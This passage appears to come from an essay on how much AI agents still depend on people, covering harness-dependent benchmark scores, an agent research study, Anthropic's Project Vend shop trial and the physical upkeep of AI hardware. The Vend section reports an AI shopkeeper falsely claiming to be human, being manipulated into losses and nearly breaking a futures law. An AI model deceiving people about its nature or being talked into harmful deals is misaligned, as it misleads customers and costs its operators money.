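The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the two harnesses is about 36 points when both use maximum effort and about 80 when both use low effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard one.

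OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

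This may also explain why reasoning effort made a large difference to Astra's performance in the Standard harness and little in the other. A model that has to reconstruct its plan on every move benefits from more reasoning each time. This doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. Perhaps it put more of its reasoning into its notes when it had no private reasoning to lose.

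ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve the games, and the model has to choose what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to succeed under these conditions. It responded similarly to OpenAI's results for Sol, with The Decoder reporting that official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Many people, including TNW's reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

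OpenAI objects that its models learn to work with retained reasoning and normally run that way, so removing it doesn't reflect how people use them. That is a good reason to use the Provider Adapter score when asking what Astra can do in practice. The adapter keeps the model's own reasoning available, which a human player's memory does without extra software, and it doesn't tell the model anything about the games or solve them for it. But the gap between the scores is a clear case of environmental dependence, since the model and the games stayed the same. On Barack and Jaegle's view, the ability would belong to Astra together with the harness, though this wouldn't change either score.

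Other results suggest Astra isn't unusual. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model a verified score of 30.2%. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, claim that the same model completed every level and scored 99.95% in their harness. Unless they used the same games, the harness can't explain the whole difference. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026 and recent Google and Anthropic models above 97%. It doesn't specify which harness they used, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the one from the Provider Adapter. These scores therefore don't show that newer models need less help from their harnesses.

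Agents can now make some of this help for themselves. In another harness, PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols, and it checked the predictions against what happened. The complaint that agents don't build tools, made in the argument about whether humans are "spiky", is no longer true in general, although people supplied the computer and the place to run the code.

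The games are also closed, like chess. ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Astra can learn an unfamiliar game very efficiently, but an agent gets no signal that it has won in a research project or a shop.

### Good engineering and poor judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work without such a signal. They took the main questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differed from the data it had seen before. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

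Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw. It had six days, its own computer, time on specialised chips, full access to the web and $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. It could hand work to copies of itself and ask AI reviewers to criticise its drafts. The original authors then reviewed its paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents searched the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They got past every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers repaired. This was better than expected, as 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had predicted that an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

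But both authors clearly rejected the results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data from the model's internal workings and concluded that no such method would help, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

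AI reviewers found many of the same faults in the agents' work that the human authors did, and none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they should have reconsidered the experiments. Both agents used less than half of their budget for model calls.

A lack of resources does not easily explain these failures. A poor harness might, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness for that model. Nearly all the same problems appeared, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused them, though a harness designed for research might work better.

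The study has other limits. It covered only two questions, and the reviewers, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. It also didn't give human researchers the same six days. The original authors had worked for months, and many people would fail to produce a publishable paper in a week. But a good researcher short of time would probably not have stopped early. In this kind of work, the agents still depended on people to choose a worthwhile question and to tell them when an answer wasn't good enough.

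### A shop with an AI manager

A shop gives quicker feedback than a research project because its bank balance goes up or down. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions were to make a profit and not go bankrupt. Its tools included web search, a place to keep notes, a way to message customers and control over prices, according to Willison's *Project Vend*. People from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, stocked the shelves.

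The shop lost money. Claude sold tungsten cubes at a loss and passed up easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic reports that Claude also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the next phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better tools, including software to track stock and customers, and added an AI manager to supervise the shopkeeper. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable and that discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager still approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Employees could still manipulate the agents, which also came close to breaking the law. For example, they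 were willing to agree a price for onions months in advance, having overlooked the US ban on trading in onion futures.

Anthropic changed the models and their surroundings at the same time, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. The company thought that making the AI shopkeeper follow procedures may have helped most. For example, it had to check an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Human shopkeepers also rely on price lists, accounts and rules about discounts, so needing procedures doesn't disqualify an agent from running a shop. But a human shopkeeper who sold stock at a loss because customers asked would probably learn to stop without a new procedure.

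The agent's customers were also part of its surroundings. In late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let a version of the same shopkeeper run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded it to give away its stock and buy a PlayStation, and it lost hundreds of dollars. The newsroom was a harder test than most shops face because its customers enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, but any agent that handles money will meet people who want to cheat it.

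The same model can also do much better at physical work with different software. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports a test in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using robotic arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. After researchers gave it tools for adjusting the speed and sending several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

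### Power, chips and repair

Today's AI agents depend on people for physical work that better software can't do, such as replacing a broken power cable. In the shop, people carried the goods, and in every other trial they built and maintained the computers. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, mostly for this kind of work.

Software can already keep computers working through many of their faults for a while. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a paper from Meta, describes 54 days of training on 16,384 specialised chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, but engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. Software restarted the job after the other interruptions and could leave out a faulty machine when necessary.

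Someone still had to repair or replace whatever was broken. Roughly 220 of the interruptions came from faults in the chips or their memory. If each of these had permanently disabled one chip, the yearly loss would have been

$$\frac{220}{16{,}384} \times \frac{365}{54} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9%. With no replacements, about 39% of the chips would still work after ten years. This is probably too pessimistic about the chips, since many faults are temporary. But it leaves out the cooling and power equipment, which can stop thousands of chips at once.

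In 2018 Microsoft sank a data centre in a sealed container off the Orkney Islands in Scotland and left its 864 servers there for two years, where nobody could repair them. They failed about an eighth as often as similar servers on land, perhaps because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody bumped into them. Servers can therefore run for years without anyone touching them, but these still depended on electricity that came through a cable from a grid that people maintained.

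Replacing the chips that AI agents run on is much harder. Chip factories move silicon between machines automatically, but specialists maintain the machines, the most advanced of which have about 100,000 parts each. The factories also depend on distant suppliers. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene halted the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, a major source of the very pure quartz that manufacturers use to hold molten silicon. People had to restore power and repair roads and railway lines before supplies could return to normal.

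| | What machines already do | What still needs people | What would show the need shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance supply and demand | Repairing storm damage, replacing worn equipment, supplying fuel | A power station recovers from unexpected breakdowns with nobody on site |
| Chips | Carry silicon between machines and run most steps | Maintaining the machines, building new ones, obtaining materials | A factory keeps up its output for a year without maintenance staff |
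| Servers | Restart work without a broken machine | Replacing broken parts, repairing pumps and cables | Robots find and fix faults that nobody rehearsed |
| Robots | Repeat practised jobs | Building and repairing the robots | Robots repair each other and make their own spare parts |

There has been some progress on the last two rows. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* describes a system, presented by Nvidia researchers in June 2026, in which AI coding agents trained robots to fit chips of the kind used in data centres. The agents tested the robots' attempts, studied the failures and improved the training code. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that robots running a Google DeepMind model sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The robots had practised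 these jobs and did them in places that people had prepared, whereas a repair often starts with something unexpected.

Robots controlled by general-purpose models do worse with their hands. Laurente-Ticong also describes a November test in which nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid. All nine could steer it around a warehouse without moving any packages, but in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. None got any laundry into a washing machine. The robot's hands may be partly to blame, and better control software might help, as it did with the bottles. For now, a robot that can walk to a broken pump may not be able to undo the bolts.

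A fall in the number of workers wouldn't by itself show that AI was becoming independent of people. Suppose keeping a data centre running takes ten kinds of work, and machines take over nine of them. The staff might shrink by 90%, but the data centre would still stop if nobody did the tenth. A test like Microsoft's would give better evidence if robots inside the data centre had to maintain both it and its power supply for a year, with nobody entering or controlling them remotely. Even this wouldn't test the dependence on chip factories if the building started with enough spare chips. If 9% of the chips failed each year, one spare for every ten in use would last the whole test.
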